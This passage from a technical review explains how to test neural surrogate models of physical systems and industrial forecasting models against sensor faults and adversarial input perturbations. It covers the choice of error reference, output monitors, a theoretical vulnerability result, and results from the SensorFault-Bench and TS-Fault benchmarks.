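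The heat-flux values are an extreme case because the formula makes them perfectly correlated. Σ then has no inverse, and a profile off the line segment has no finite distance. Real readings contain noise, which makes the distance finite. If each value carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 kW/m², an altered end value of 6.3 adds nearly 4,000 to D², while the 1% cut-off for 102 inputs is 138. With noise of 1 kW/m², it adds only about 40, and the check would catch it roughly half the time. Whether such a monitor works thus depends on how noisy the plant's own profiles are, which a tester can learn from plant records but not from noise-free simulations.

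### What the output monitor caught

Roy and colleagues also applied a simple monitor to the outputs. It raises an alarm when an output lies more than three standard deviations from the mean output for clean test inputs. The table gives the percentage of successful perturbations that raised no alarm.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 100% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
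| NOMAD | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| S-DeepONet | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| POD-DeepONet | 100% | 28.2% | 1.3% | 0% |

The success threshold for these figures varies between 10% and 30%, so small differences between them mean little. The drop is just as clear for POD-DeepONet, where the threshold is 10% throughout.

This is probably because most successful single-input perturbations change the velocity or the temperature to another ordinary value. The surrogate then returns a field that would be normal for a plant running under those conditions. The monitor compares each output with outputs from all operating conditions, so it can detect a strange field but can't detect when a normal field belongs to a different state of the plant. A plant owner therefore shouldn't rely on the monitor to catch the effects of a single bad reading.

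The monitor did fairly well, however, when three or more inputs were altered, which changes how the study's main result should be read. The abstract reports errors of 37% to 63% that remain "completely undetectable by standard validation metrics". No single-input perturbation moved any model's output by more than 40%. The 63% error and the 94.5% success rate both come from S-DeepONet with at least three altered inputs, where the monitor flagged every successful perturbation. These perturbations were also not small, since at k = 3 the relative change in S-DeepONet's input was about the same as the relative change in its output. The largest errors and the undetected errors therefore come from different perturbations, and a test report should state for each failure whether the plant's existing checks would have flagged it.

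### Building physical limits into the perturbation

Instead of correcting unrealistic candidates, a tester can build perturbations that are smooth from the start. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, do this for Burgers' equation, a standard test problem about a wave that steepens and spreads out. Their surrogate receives the initial wave as 64 values and predicts its later shape. Each perturbation adds a bump centered at position c:

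δⱼ = m · exp(−(j − c)² / (2 · 5²))

The bump has a height m between −0.3 and 0.3 and covers about 20 of the 64 points. It is meant to represent noise in a cluster of neighboring sensors or calibration drift across a region.

The search varies only two numbers, m and c. The bumps are large, up to 30–60% of a typical wave's peak, but they contain no spikes, because the added amount changes by at most 0.036 from one point to the next. They also resemble the training data. The clean waves are sums of four sine-like components, and more than 99% of a bump's energy (the sum of its squared values) lies in a constant shift plus components with those same four wavelengths, compared with 14% for a change to a single point. The formula as written is flawed because the bump doesn't wrap around, although the domain is periodic and its last point is next to its first. A bump centered near either end would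 therefore create a jump unless the search keeps it away from there.

Huang and colleagues use a more general version for one of their four problems. They build the perturbation from a fixed set of smooth waves, let the search choose only the coefficients, and cap these relative to the clean input's coefficients. They note that the smoothness comes from the choice of waves, not the cap. They search with gradients, but the construction works equally well with queries alone. For the heat exchanger, a tester could add small multiples of sin(πz/H), sin(2πz/H) and sin(3πz/H) to the profile. The ends would stay at zero, and the search would choose three coefficients instead of 100 values. This would suit a heater whose output shifts gradually along the channel, but not a single failed sensor.

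When the surrogate's input is a flow field, the governing equations apply to it directly. *Staying on the Attractor* (Dai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies surrogates that predict the next state of a turbulent flow from the current one, on a grid of about two million points. The fluid is incompressible, so the flow field must be divergence-free, meaning that as much fluid flows into every small volume as flows out. After each step of the search, the program removes the part of the perturbation that violates this condition. It also removes the finest scales, which the solver cannot represent properly, and rescales the perturbation to 5% of the size of the state.

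The condition is linear, so the correction takes little computation. The program splits the field into waves and removes the part of each wave's velocity that points along its direction of travel. If a wave travels in the x direction and its velocity has components 3 along x and 4 along y, the corrected velocity is 0 along x and 4 along y. The correction doesn't require a solver run. Dai and colleagues search with gradients and call the solver only after the search, once for each state they select. A tester could apply the same correction to candidates in a search that uses only queries.

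A divergence-free state is still not necessarily one that the flow could reach. Dai and colleagues call a state "solver-compatible" if the solver can start from it and "admissible" if it could be a state of the flow. They also show that solver compatibility alone can achieve little. When they made every prediction of an ordinary surrogate divergence-free, its energy left the plausible range at step 14 instead of step 13. One reason may be that such conditions apply to each moment separately and don't ensure that one state could follow from another, as *Enforcing governing equation constraints in neural PDE solvers via training-free projections* points out.

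Dai and colleagues deliberately test states that the real flow would not reach. Their surrogate uses each prediction as its next input, so small errors soon lead it to such states. For any surrogate that runs this way, the realistic inputs include its own outputs. A tester can collect these inputs with queries alone, by running the surrogate for a while from ordinary starting states and recording its inputs.

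## Deciding what the surrogate's output is compared with

A search for damaging inputs has to maximize some error, measured against a reference. Let F be the surrogate, G the solver, x the clean input and d the perturbation. The surrogate's output for the perturbed input is F(x+d), and a tester can compare it with any of three other fields.

| Name | Comparison | What it measures | New solver run? |
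|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | F(x+d) with F(x) | How strongly the surrogate responds to the perturbation | No |
| Operational error | F(x+d) with G(x) | How badly the surrogate misleads operators when a reading is false and the plant has not changed | No, if x is a solved case |
| Model error | F(x+d) with G(x+d) | How far the surrogate is from the solver on the same input | Yes |

G(x+d) is the re-solved solution, the solver's output computed again for the perturbed input.

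Suppose a solver computes 2x and its surrogate computes 2.02x. The true input is 10, but a faulty sensor reads 12, so the surrogate outputs 24.24. It would have output 20.2 for the true input, so the output change is 20%. The correct value for the plant is 20, so the operational error is 21%. The solver would have returned 24 for a reading of 12, so the model error is only 1%. A perfect surrogate, which computes exactly 2x, would have no model error, but its output change and operational error would both be 20%. With a success threshold of 10%, a test based on either of those two measures would count the search as successful even though the model is perfect.

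The operational error is the sum of two parts:

F(x+d) − G(x) = [F(x+d) − G(x+d)] + [G(x+d) − G(x)]

The first bracket is the surrogate's own error, and the second is the error that even a perfect model would make given the wrong reading. In the example, 4.24 = 0.24 + 4, so nearly all of the error comes from the sensor.

The relevant measure depends on what has happened in the plant. If a flow meter drifts or an attacker falsifies its reading, the plant is still at x, and the operational error describes the harm. If an optimizer chooses new settings, the plant moves to x+d, and the model error is the relevant measure. The surrogate in the example would serve the optimizer well but mislead the operators with the faulty sensor. Replacing it with the solver would help those operators very little.

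### What a change in inlet velocity really does

In the heat-exchanger study, Roy and colleagues search for perturbations that maximize the change in the surrogate's output, measured as the distance between F(x+d) and F(x) relative to the size of F(x). They never run the solver on a perturbed input. Most of the successful single-input perturbations altered the inlet velocity or temperature, and the real flow should respond to both.

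The search may raise the inlet velocity of a clean run from 4.0 to 4.77 meters per second, an increase of 19%. If the flow pattern stays roughly the same, velocities throughout the channel also rise by about 19%. The pressure drop along the channel rises by 19% if it is proportional to speed, as in slow flow dominated by friction, and by 42% if it is proportional to the square of the speed, as when inertia dominates. The simulated flow is laminar, with Reynolds numbers (the ratio of inertia to friction) between 1,200 and 3,500, so the true increase is probably between these two figures. A perfect surrogate would reproduce these changes in velocity and pressure.

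The surrogates did well on the 310 held-out runs, which is also direct evidence of their accuracy on such inputs. An input with a velocity of 4.77 and an unchanged temperature and heat-flux profile is an operating condition of the same kind as those runs. The search could still have found inputs where the surrogates are unusually inaccurate, but most of the successful single-input perturbations probably changed the surrogate's output from one correct answer to another.

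The 19% is below the study's main success threshold of 30%, but this does not rule out physics alone as the cause of the successes, because the two percentages seem to be in different units. Training rescales each output so that its lowest value becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1, and the attack errors appear to be in these scaled units. For successful single-input perturbations, the study reports average pressure errors of 61% to 73%, whereas an ordinary change of pressure measured in pascals could not exceed about 4%, because the training pressures all lie between 98,450 and 102,380 pascals.

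Scaling changes the percentages a great deal. The main velocity component ranges from −0.82 to 6.34 meters per second, so 4.0 scales to 0.35 and 4.77 to 0.56, and the same 19% increase becomes a 62% increase. At a wall, where the velocity is always zero, the scaled value stays at −0.77. The result for a whole field depends on how many points are of each kind, so without the data one can't say how a perfect surrogate would score against the 30% threshold. Its score could well exceed the threshold in some cases.

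The units also affect the main comparison, between clean and attacked accuracy. MIMONet's validation loss is a mean squared error of 0.012, presumably in scaled units, since the training loss uses them. That is a typical error of 0.11 on a scale where values barely exceed 1, so the relative error on clean inputs would be roughly 11% or more. The study reports 1.34% on unscaled outputs. If the attack errors are in scaled units, MIMONet's largest output change of 38% is about three times its clean error, and the reported factor of 25 comes mostly from mixing units. Anyone with the models could check this in minutes by computing both errors in the same units.

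The errors for each output are another hint that the single-input results reflect physics. For MIMONet, the average errors in successful cases were 73% for pressure and 17%, 15% and 35% for the three velocity components. For NOMAD, which combines its inputs quite differently, they were 72%, 17%, 15% and 35%. The figures for S-DeepONet and POD-DeepONet also resemble each other. Networks with unrelated flaws would be unlikely to agree this closely, although networks trained on the same data can share a flaw.

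When the search may alter three inputs, S-DeepONet's average errors in two of the velocity components rise from about 14% to about 38%, while POD-DeepONet's stay the same. In half of S-DeepONet's successful cases, the search altered only heat-flux values, and the output changed by 43% on average. For a profile with a peak of 14 kilowatts per square meter, raising the last three values to the permitted maximum adds about 6% to the total heat. The real flow seems unlikely to change by 43% in response, so this is probably a defect in the model. A few Fluent runs would show whether it is.

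### What Theorem 9 proves

Roy and colleagues also argue from theory that accurate surrogates must be vulnerable. Let s be the true system's sensitivity to its most influential input, meaning the rate at which the whole output field changes with that input. Let r be the largest change the attacker may make to any one input, and ε the surrogate's error. Theorem 9 assumes that the surrogate is within ε of the solver near the clean input, and that its sensitivities are within Lε of the solver's, where L is a constant. Then there is a perturbation for which

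‖F(x+d) − F(x)‖ ≥ r·s − r·L·ε − (terms of order r²)

As the surrogate improves, ε and the term containing it go to zero. For small r, the guaranteed output change then approaches r·s, the amount the true system itself responds. This follows because if the surrogate's slopes approach the solver's, its responses must too.

The earlier example follows this pattern. The solver computes 2x, so the true response to an input change of 2 is 4. A surrogate that computes 2.02x responds by 4.04, and a better one that computes 2.002x responds by 4.004. The two surrogates' model errors at the altered input are 0.24 and 0.024, respectively.

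The paper calls this result an impossibility theorem and concludes that the vulnerabilities are "not engineering failures but intrinsic consequences of faithful operator approximation". That conclusion is fair for the threat the paper considers, because no amount of extra training can protect operators from a false sensor reading that the surrogate faithfully follows. A plant owner who learns this from the theorem will spend money on the velocity and temperature sensors, which are the inputs Roy and colleagues recommend protecting.

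Their choice to measure the output change is also defensible for this purpose. Before either is divided by the size of the reference field, the output change and the operational error differ by at most the surrogate's error on the clean input. If the surrogate is accurate on clean inputs, the output change is therefore a good estimate of the harm from a false reading, and computing it doesn't require a solver.

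However, the theorem does not show that the model has a defect. It assumes that the surrogate stays within ε of the solver near the clean input, so for any perturbation in that neighborhood, the model error is at most ε and shrinks to zero as the surrogate improves. A Fluent simulation that received the same false velocity would produce nearly the same wrong field. The theorem also does not fully match the models in the study, because the paper justifies the assumption about sensitivities for networks with smooth activation functions, while the four tested networks mostly use ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

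The distinction matters most when someone chooses a remedy. A corollary lists four options: tightening the limits on the inputs, restricting the outputs to a small set of shapes, training the network to spread its sensitivity over more inputs, and accepting lower accuracy. Tighter limits do little harm if they match the plant's operating range. The other three, unlike adding a second flow meter, risk making the surrogate respond wrongly when the velocity really changes. In the extreme case, a surrogate that ignored inlet velocity would show no output change under any attack on the flow meter, but it would be useless as soon as someone sped up the pump. Huang and colleagues warn against penalizing the output change because some physical systems do respond strongly to small changes in their inputs.

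### What a search finds depends on what it maximizes

A search for defects may explore the wrong inputs if it maximizes the output change. Sun tested this on three standard problems: Burgers' equation, Darcy flow (steady seepage through a porous material) and the Navier–Stokes equations for a two-dimensional flow. The surrogates were Fourier neural operators, which process their input partly as a sum of waves. For each problem, Sun ran separate searches to maximize the output change, the operational error and the model error, with the same limit on the perturbation. Sun then ran the solver on the input each search found and recorded the model error.

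The table gives the average model error that each search reached. The errors are absolute, so they are comparable within a row but not between problems.

| Problem and size limit | Search on output change | Search on operational error | Search on model error | Cases where the search on model error did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 50 of 50 |
| Burgers, 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 | 50 of 50 |
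| Darcy flow, 100 cells | 0.0254 | 0.0256 | 0.0307 | 14 of 20 |
| Darcy flow, 875 cells | 0.0288 | 0.0309 | 0.0771 | 20 of 20 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 | 20 of 20 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 | 18 of 20 |

The Burgers rows are the most worrying for a tester. When the perturbation limit grew eightfold, the search for large output changes found nothing worse than before, while the search for large model errors found inputs more than five times as bad. A tester who ran only the first search would conclude that larger perturbations posed no extra risk. Sun plausibly suggests that the surrogate and the solver can respond most strongly in the same directions, so a search for large responses tends to find inputs where both outputs change together. The two disagree in other directions, which are often more oscillatory.

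For one Navier–Stokes input shown in the paper, the search raised the model error from 34.82 to 263.9, a factor of 7.6. The solver recomputed the correct answer for the altered input, so the increase reflects a defect no matter how much the true flow changed. The averages in the table are better evidence of what to expect than this single example.

Sun's search used gradients of both the surrogate and the solver, which a black-box tester doesn't have. A query-only search could also maximize the model error, but it would need a solver run for every candidate, which is infeasible for the heat exchanger. Using more gradient information tended to produce larger errors, but at the largest Navier–Stokes limit, a variant that used only part of it reached a higher average model error than the full method.

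Two substitutes that need less computation than the solver guided the search poorly. One replaces the re-solved solution with the stored solution for the nearest input in a library of up to 20,000 solved cases. Sun found that these searches usually ended at smaller model errors than searches that used the solver. The other needs no solutions. It inserts the surrogate's output into the governing equations and measures the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. On Darcy flow, the search on the residual reached a model error of about 0.0245 at every limit, smaller than any other search in the table.

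A small residual can still be informative, depending on the equation. For a linear problem Au = f, where f is the input and u the solution, the residual of the surrogate's output is r = A·F(f) − f. The solver's output satisfies A·G(f) = f, so r = A·[F(f) − G(f)], and the model error F(f) − G(f) is A⁻¹r. If A⁻¹ amplifies little, a small residual guarantees a small model error. Huang and colleagues studied the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibration, at several frequencies. The largest amplification was 0.528 near a resonance and 0.031 further away, so the same residual could mean an error 17 times as large, and a residual limit that is safe in one operating condition may be unsafe in another.

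The heat-exchanger surrogate doesn't output temperature, so a tester can't check the full equations, but they can check conservation of mass without running Fluent. In a steady incompressible flow, the same volume passes through every cross-section of the channel each second. If the inlet velocity is 4.77 meters per second and the predicted field carries less volume through a cross-section than that velocity implies, the surrogate is wrong.

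### Measuring the surrogate's response against the true one

A large output change becomes much more informative when the tester knows how much the solver's output would have changed. Huang and colleagues measure both, and also the mismatch between them:

mismatch = ‖[F(x+d) − F(x)] − [G(x+d) − G(x)]‖ / ‖d‖

The table gives the results for a standard physics-informed DeepONet, which is trained by reducing the residual of the governing equations. The perturbations are the smaller of the two sizes in the study, and each response is the size of the output change divided by the size of the perturbation.

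| Problem | Solver's response | Surrogate's response | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction | 0.113 | 9.64 | 9.63 |
| Poisson | 0.0084 | 9.72 | 9.71 |
| Burgers | 0.328 | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| Helmholtz, away from resonance | 0.0143 | 0.0140 | 0.0035 |

Heat conduction smooths out irregularities, so the true response is small. The surrogate responded about 86 times as strongly, so almost all of its output change was error. In a system like this, a tester could reach the right conclusion from the output change alone. In the Helmholtz row, however, the two responses are almost equal in size, but the mismatch is a quarter of the true response because the surrogate's output changed partly in the wrong way. A comparison of sizes alone would have missed this error.

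The same study shows that a surrogate can be sensitive without being inaccurate. Close to resonance, the true system amplifies its most influential inputs 17 times as much as it does further away. The most robust surrogate's amplification there was 0.514, close to the exact 0.528, and its relative error against the re-solved solution was 2.8%, compared with 6.1% away from resonance. A test that ranked the two cases by output change per unit of perturbation would have marked the more accurate surrogate as the more vulnerable.

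Huang and colleagues compare three surrogate networks under one common perturbation. They generate it against the standard network by maximizing the operational error, then apply it unchanged to all three networks and compare every output with the same re-solved solution, so one solver run is enough for all three. In the heat problem, the standard network had the lowest error on clean inputs, at 1.2%, compared with 2.0% and 2.3% for the two networks trained on perturbed inputs. Under the common perturbation the order reversed, with errors of 54%, 5.3% and 2.7% respectively.

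This protocol gives every model the same input and compares its output with the same answer. But it favors the two other networks, because the search targeted the standard network's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues therefore describe it as a common stability test, not a worst case for each model. A buyer choosing between products should generate perturbations against each product, run every perturbation on all of them, and re-solve each perturbed input once.

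Dai and colleagues give the clearest example of distinguishing a surrogate's defects from the physics it models. They studied turbulence, where it would be easy to blame strong sensitivity on chaos. They added perturbations 0.1% of the size of the flow field and measured the factor by which one time step multiplied them, both in the solver and in a surrogate trained on ordinary simulation data.

| Perturbation | Solver | Surrogate |
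|---|---|---|
| Worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |
| In the shape of the surrogate's own error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Random | 0.417 | 1.04 |

In its worst direction, the surrogate nearly tripled a perturbation in a single step, while the solver never amplified one by more than 3.6%. The search on the solver might have missed a worse direction, but that direction would have to be far worse to match the surrogate's. The worst directions of the two were also nearly perpendicular. Their cosine never exceeded 0.004 in absolute value, which is not far from what unrelated directions would give in a space with millions of dimensions. The surrogate therefore had an instability of its own, in a direction that the training data did not constrain, rather than an exaggerated version of a real instability of the flow.

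The last row of the table shows a defect that a test of output change alone would miss. Viscosity removes most of a random fine-grained perturbation within one step, so the solver's factor is 0.417. The surrogate kept all of it, and its factor of 1.04 looks harmless unless it is compared with the solver's.

These measurements were also somewhat useful for predicting failure. Across seven versions of the surrogate, those with larger worst-case amplification generally failed sooner when run on their own outputs (rank correlation −0.93), whereas single-step error did not predict failure. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that seven versions are too few to establish a rule.

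### Searching on the surrogate, then re-solving a sample

When the solver is slow, the workable compromise is to search on the surrogate alone and run the solver only on the cases the search finds, as Dai and colleagues did for turbulence.

Roy and colleagues ran 4,960 searches, one for each combination of 310 inputs, four models and four sparsity budgets. At 45 to 90 minutes per Fluent run, re-solving every result would take 155 to 310 days on one machine. Re-solving 100 of them to check whether the reported failures are real would take 75 to 150 hours, less than a week. That is modest compared with the training data, which took at least 48 days of the same computing.

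A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Run the search on the surrogate, maximizing the output change, and save the final perturbed input from every search, including the unsuccessful ones.
2. Re-run the solver on two or three clean inputs with known solutions, to confirm that the mesh and settings match those behind the training data.
3. Draw a random sample of the successful perturbations and re-solve them. Then re-solve the few with the largest output changes, and keep these separate, because they don't represent the rest.
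4. Re-solve some inputs that the search did not select, including a few on which the surrogate barely responded.
5. For each re-solved input, compute the output change, the operational error, the model error and the true change from G(x) to G(x+d).

The last step requires no solver runs beyond the one that computes G(x+d), because the held-out data already contain G(x) and the surrogate returns F(x) and F(x+d) in milliseconds.

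The random sample gives an estimate with a known uncertainty. If 60 of 100 re-solved perturbations are defects, the true share among all the successful ones is probably between 50% and 69% (a 95% interval). Splitting the 100 runs evenly over four models and four budgets would leave about six per combination, too few to say much about any of them. It's better to use the runs on the model intended for the plant, with the sparsity budget that fits the plant's threat model.

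The tester can also save simulation runs by checking which inputs the search changed. If it changed only velocity or temperature, interpolating between nearby runs among the 1,546 existing simulations should give a reasonable estimate of what a new run would produce. Most new runs should go to perturbations that alter individual heat-flux values, since no existing simulation resembles those cases.

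The fourth step is needed because a search for large output changes can never find an input on which the surrogate fails to respond when it should. POD-DeepONet, for example, hardly responds to the heat flux at all. If the real flow does respond, the surrogate is wrong but appears perfectly robust. Comparing differently built surrogates on the same perturbed input takes little compute and can find candidates for this step. If two of them disagree by much more than their errors on clean inputs, at least one must be wrong, and running the solver can show which. Agreement is weaker evidence because both may have learned the same mistake. Sun also suggests using coarse-grid solvers to choose candidates for the full solver to check, but has not tested this.

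The success threshold should depend on the comparison. A threshold for operational error should come from the plant, for example the pressure error at which an operator would make the wrong decision. A threshold for model error can be much lower. If the clean error is 1.5%, a model error of 5% on a realistic input is a sign of trouble, whereas an output change of 5% may mean only that somebody adjusted a pump. Both errors should be in physical units, and for pressure, the outlet pressure should be subtracted first. Otherwise, the roughly 100,000 pascals shared by every point will make any error look small.

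The solver can also be wrong. It may converge poorly on a jagged heat-flux profile, or its answer may depend on the mesh. When the surrogate's error is close to the threshold, the tester should repeat the solver run on a finer mesh before calling the error a defect.

Many buyers won't have the solver, or the mesh and settings that the vendor used. They can still measure the output change, and for simple inputs such as velocity they can compare it with a rule of thumb like the 19% to 42% above. For other inputs, they can send the vendor a list of perturbed inputs and ask for the solver's outputs. The vendor doesn't have to reveal the weights, and it gets solved cases on which the surrogate fails, which are useful for retraining.

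## Running a fixed set of sensor faults

The simplest black-box test applies every fault on a fixed list to each held-out input at several set severities and records the operational error, measured against the solver's stored answer for the clean input. For the heat exchanger, testing six faults at ten severities on all 310 held-out inputs would take 18,600 queries, or about 40 seconds of computing, with no new Fluent runs. Searching for the worst single-input perturbation of the same inputs takes almost 1.9 million queries.

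A fixed list also lets a buyer compare how two vendors' surrogates handle the same fault, such as a flow meter reading 5% too high, whereas a search finds different perturbations for each surrogate. The list can include faults that the plant's staff have recorded. But a surrogate can handle every listed fault and still fail on an unlisted one, such as the kind of three-input perturbation that Roy and colleagues found by searching. A bad result is a good reason to reject or repair a surrogate, but passing is only weak evidence about the worst case and no evidence about a deliberate attacker.

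Most published tests of this kind use forecasting models, which predict a plant's future sensor readings from its past ones.

### A single robustness score

Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, tested nine types of network on six datasets, including readings from electricity transformers and a small water treatment plant. They applied ten disturbances, each to 10% of the sensors. Eight of these were a constant offset, a shrinking signal, noise, a frozen sensor, missing data, an outlier, sampling that is too fast, and sampling that is too slow. The other two, an invalid state and rapid switching between two valid states, affect only discrete signals, such as a valve's position.

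A severity s runs from 0, where the disturbance has no effect, to 1, the strongest level they consider realistic. For each test window, they divide the model's clean error by its error under the disturbance. Averaging this ratio over all windows and severities gives a score for that disturbance, and multiplying the ten scores gives the model's robustness:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × R₁₀

A score of 1 means no harm, and a score near 0 means failure. Windmann and colleagues multiply the scores because an average could hide a complete failure under one disturbance, while the minimum would ignore moderate harm from the others. If a model scores 1 on nine disturbances and 0.1 on the tenth, the average is 0.91 but the product is 0.1. However, a model that scores 0.8 on all ten has a product of 0.11, so readers can't tell from the product alone whether one fault was disastrous or all ten were tolerable.

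The formula also hides rare but very large errors within a single disturbance, because it divides the clean error by the error under the fault in each window and then averages those ratios. If a fault leaves 99 windows unaffected and multiplies the error in one by 1,000, the score is still 0.99. Dividing the average error under the fault by the average clean error would show an elevenfold increase.

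DLinear, a simple linear model, had the lowest average test error of the nine (0.26) and also the lowest robustness score (0.28). LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input step by step, had the highest robustness score (0.64), but its test error was 0.50. Scores varied widely between datasets, so the order in the middle of the ranking means little.

DLinear has the lowest robustness score, but by a rough estimate it would still be much more accurate than LSTM under a typical disturbance, so the scores alone are not a reason to prefer LSTM. The tenth roots of the two scores are 0.88 for DLinear and 0.96 for LSTM, which means that a typical disturbance raised DLinear's error by about 14% and LSTM's by about 5%. DLinear's error would then be 0.29 and LSTM's 0.52.

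### The faults in SensorFault-Bench

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from partly the same team, presents SensorFault-Bench, which reports error under fault separately. Its four datasets of hourly readings cover air quality in Beijing (12 input channels), a wind turbine (65), an electricity transformer (7) and freeway traffic around San Francisco (862). Every model receives the last 96 hours of data. For Beijing and the turbine, it predicts one quantity, fine-particle pollution or power output, for the next 6 hours. For the transformer and the freeways, it predicts every channel for the next 96 hours.

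The benchmark applies eight faults, one at a time. The table gives their strongest settings, where SD is the channel's standard deviation in the training data.

| Family | Fault | Effect on the input | Setting at severity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | Adds a constant offset | 0.75 SD |
| Value | Attenuation | Shrinks the signal toward its mean | 25% of its size |
| Value | Noise | Adds random noise | 1 SD |
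| Value | Spike | Raises one reading per channel | 7.5 SD |
| Timing | TimeStretch | Replays half the window too slowly | 5 times slower |
| Timing | TimeCompress | Replays half the window too fast, then repeats the last value | 10 times faster |
| Availability | StuckSensor | Freezes a channel at its last valid reading | Almost the whole window |
| Availability | MissingData | Fills a gap in all channels with the last valid readings | Half the window |

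Each test window has a severity drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For every fault except MissingData, a higher severity also affects more channels, up to half of them. At severity 0.5, the Noise fault adds noise of 0.5 SD to 17 of the turbine's 65 channels, and at severity 1, it adds noise of 1 SD to 33.

Developers may train on seven further faults that are not scored: straight-line and curved drift, constant and growing gain errors, two kinds of clipping, and bursts of lost data. They may not train on the eight scored faults, because a good score might then reflect only that training.

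### Why degradation and absolute error both matter

The benchmark reports three quantities for each model, all based on the mean squared error:

- Clean error is the error on unaltered inputs.
- Worst-scenario degradation is the error under a fault divided by the clean error, for whichever of the eight faults makes this ratio largest.
- Worst-scenario error is the error under that same fault, without the division.

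In an invented example, Model A has a clean error of 1.0 and an error of 1.8 under its worst fault, so its degradation is 1.8. Model B's errors are 3.0 and 3.3, so its degradation is 1.1. Model B degrades less, but it has higher errors than Model A both on clean inputs and under its worst fault. A model that gives the same output for every input would have a perfect degradation of 1.

Absolute error alone can also be misleading. Suppose the developer retrains Model A, and its errors fall to 0.8 without the fault and 1.6 with it. The error under fault fell only because the model is more accurate overall. Degradation rose from 1.8 to 2.0, so the model now depends more on its sensors working.

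On the freeway data, for example, PatchTST, a transformer network, had a clean error of 0.453 and a worst-scenario error of 0.759, a degradation ratio of 1.68. A rule that repeats the readings from 24 hours earlier had a lower ratio, 1.21, but larger errors: 1.270 on clean data and 1.537 in the worst scenario.

"Worst scenario" here means the worst of eight averages, not the worst input. Each average includes many mild faults. For a linear model with a fixed set of noisy channels, the added squared error grows with the square of the severity, so an average degradation of 1.3 would correspond to 1.9 at full severity.

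### What the benchmark found

The table gives the best of seven models on each measure.

| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Lowest degradation | Lowest worst-scenario error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | GRU, 0.281 | TSMixer, 1.153 | GRU, 0.352 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 1.064 | GRU, 0.368 |
| Transformer | PatchTST, 0.431 | GRU, 1.064 | DLinear, 0.548 |
| Freeways | PatchTST, 0.453 | DLinear, 1.177 | ModernTCN, 0.728 |

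Beijing was the only dataset for which the most accurate model on clean data also had the lowest error under fault. Windmann and colleagues rightly conclude that clean error can't substitute for the other two measures. Degradation is no better a substitute, since for both Beijing and the transformer, the model with the lowest degradation had the highest clean error of all seven.

But on these datasets, the models with the lowest clean error did almost as well under their worst faults as the best model did. Their errors were 8% higher for the turbine, 4% higher for the freeways and 3% higher for the transformer. For the freeways, MissingData is the worst fault for both PatchTST and ModernTCN. ModernTCN has the lower error under that fault, but its clean error of 0.575 is higher than PatchTST's, so its average error would be lower only if such gaps were present at least about 80% of the time.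 An operator with a strict error limit during faults might still prefer ModernTCN.

Two versions of the same network can differ greatly in how much faults degrade them, which is a stronger reason to run the test. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST on the Beijing data three times with different random seeds, choosing the settings by clean accuracy each time. The clean errors were 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but the degradations were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. The second version was very sensitive to spikes, although its clean error was close to the other two. Testers should therefore use the exact model that will run in the plant and repeat the test after every retraining.

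Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, received no training on any of the four datasets. It did about as well as repeating the last reading on the Beijing data, and slightly worse on the turbine data. It had the highest degradation of any model on the transformer (1.45) and freeway (1.91) data, both when sensors froze. Its error on the freeway data rose from 0.602 to 1.150 under this fault, while value faults raised it by at most 12%. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a model without task-specific training is less able to distinguish a frozen sensor from a stable process, but they did not test this.

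### Which training methods helped

A benchmark measures a model's fragility but doesn't reduce it, as *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) points out. Windmann and colleagues therefore also compared seven methods meant to make models more robust. The table gives the average change in worst-scenario degradation for five of them; negative numbers are improvements.

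| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Freeways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (on inputs altered to increase the error) | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Randomized training (on randomly altered inputs) | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation (on the seven training faults) | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble (combining several models' predictions) | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
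| RevIN (rescaling each channel by its recent mean and spread) | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

Adversarial and randomized training helped most for Beijing and the turbine, where value faults usually did the most damage. The gains persisted when the researchers repeated the training with two other seeds.

Fault augmentation helped most on average for the freeways, where missing and frozen data did the most damage, but nearly all of the benefit came from PatchTST. With PatchTST excluded, average degradation on the freeways rose slightly with augmentation in all three training runs. These results are weak evidence that training on one set of faults helps models handle others.

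RevIN is the clearest example of the risk of choosing a method by clean error alone. It lowered clean error by 0.063 on the freeways but raised the worst-scenario error by 0.071. A likely reason is that a lasting fault distorts the mean and spread that RevIN uses to rescale the whole channel.

### What the list leaves out

Both benchmarks apply one fault at a time, whereas real faults can occur together or cause one another. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 forecasting models on four more complex faults, including a sensor failure that spreads to related channels. It places each fault in a part of the input that matters most to the forecast. It finds these parts partly by hiding stretches of data and measuring how far a reference model's prediction moves. More accurate models tended to be less robust, and the model with the second-lowest error on clean data became the worst.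 Every catastrophic failure involved a fault that altered patterns in the data, such as the relations between channels.

These results should worry anyone who relies on single faults, but the scoring always compares the forecast with the original future, even when the fault represents a real change in the system. A model that correctly followed such a change would lose points.

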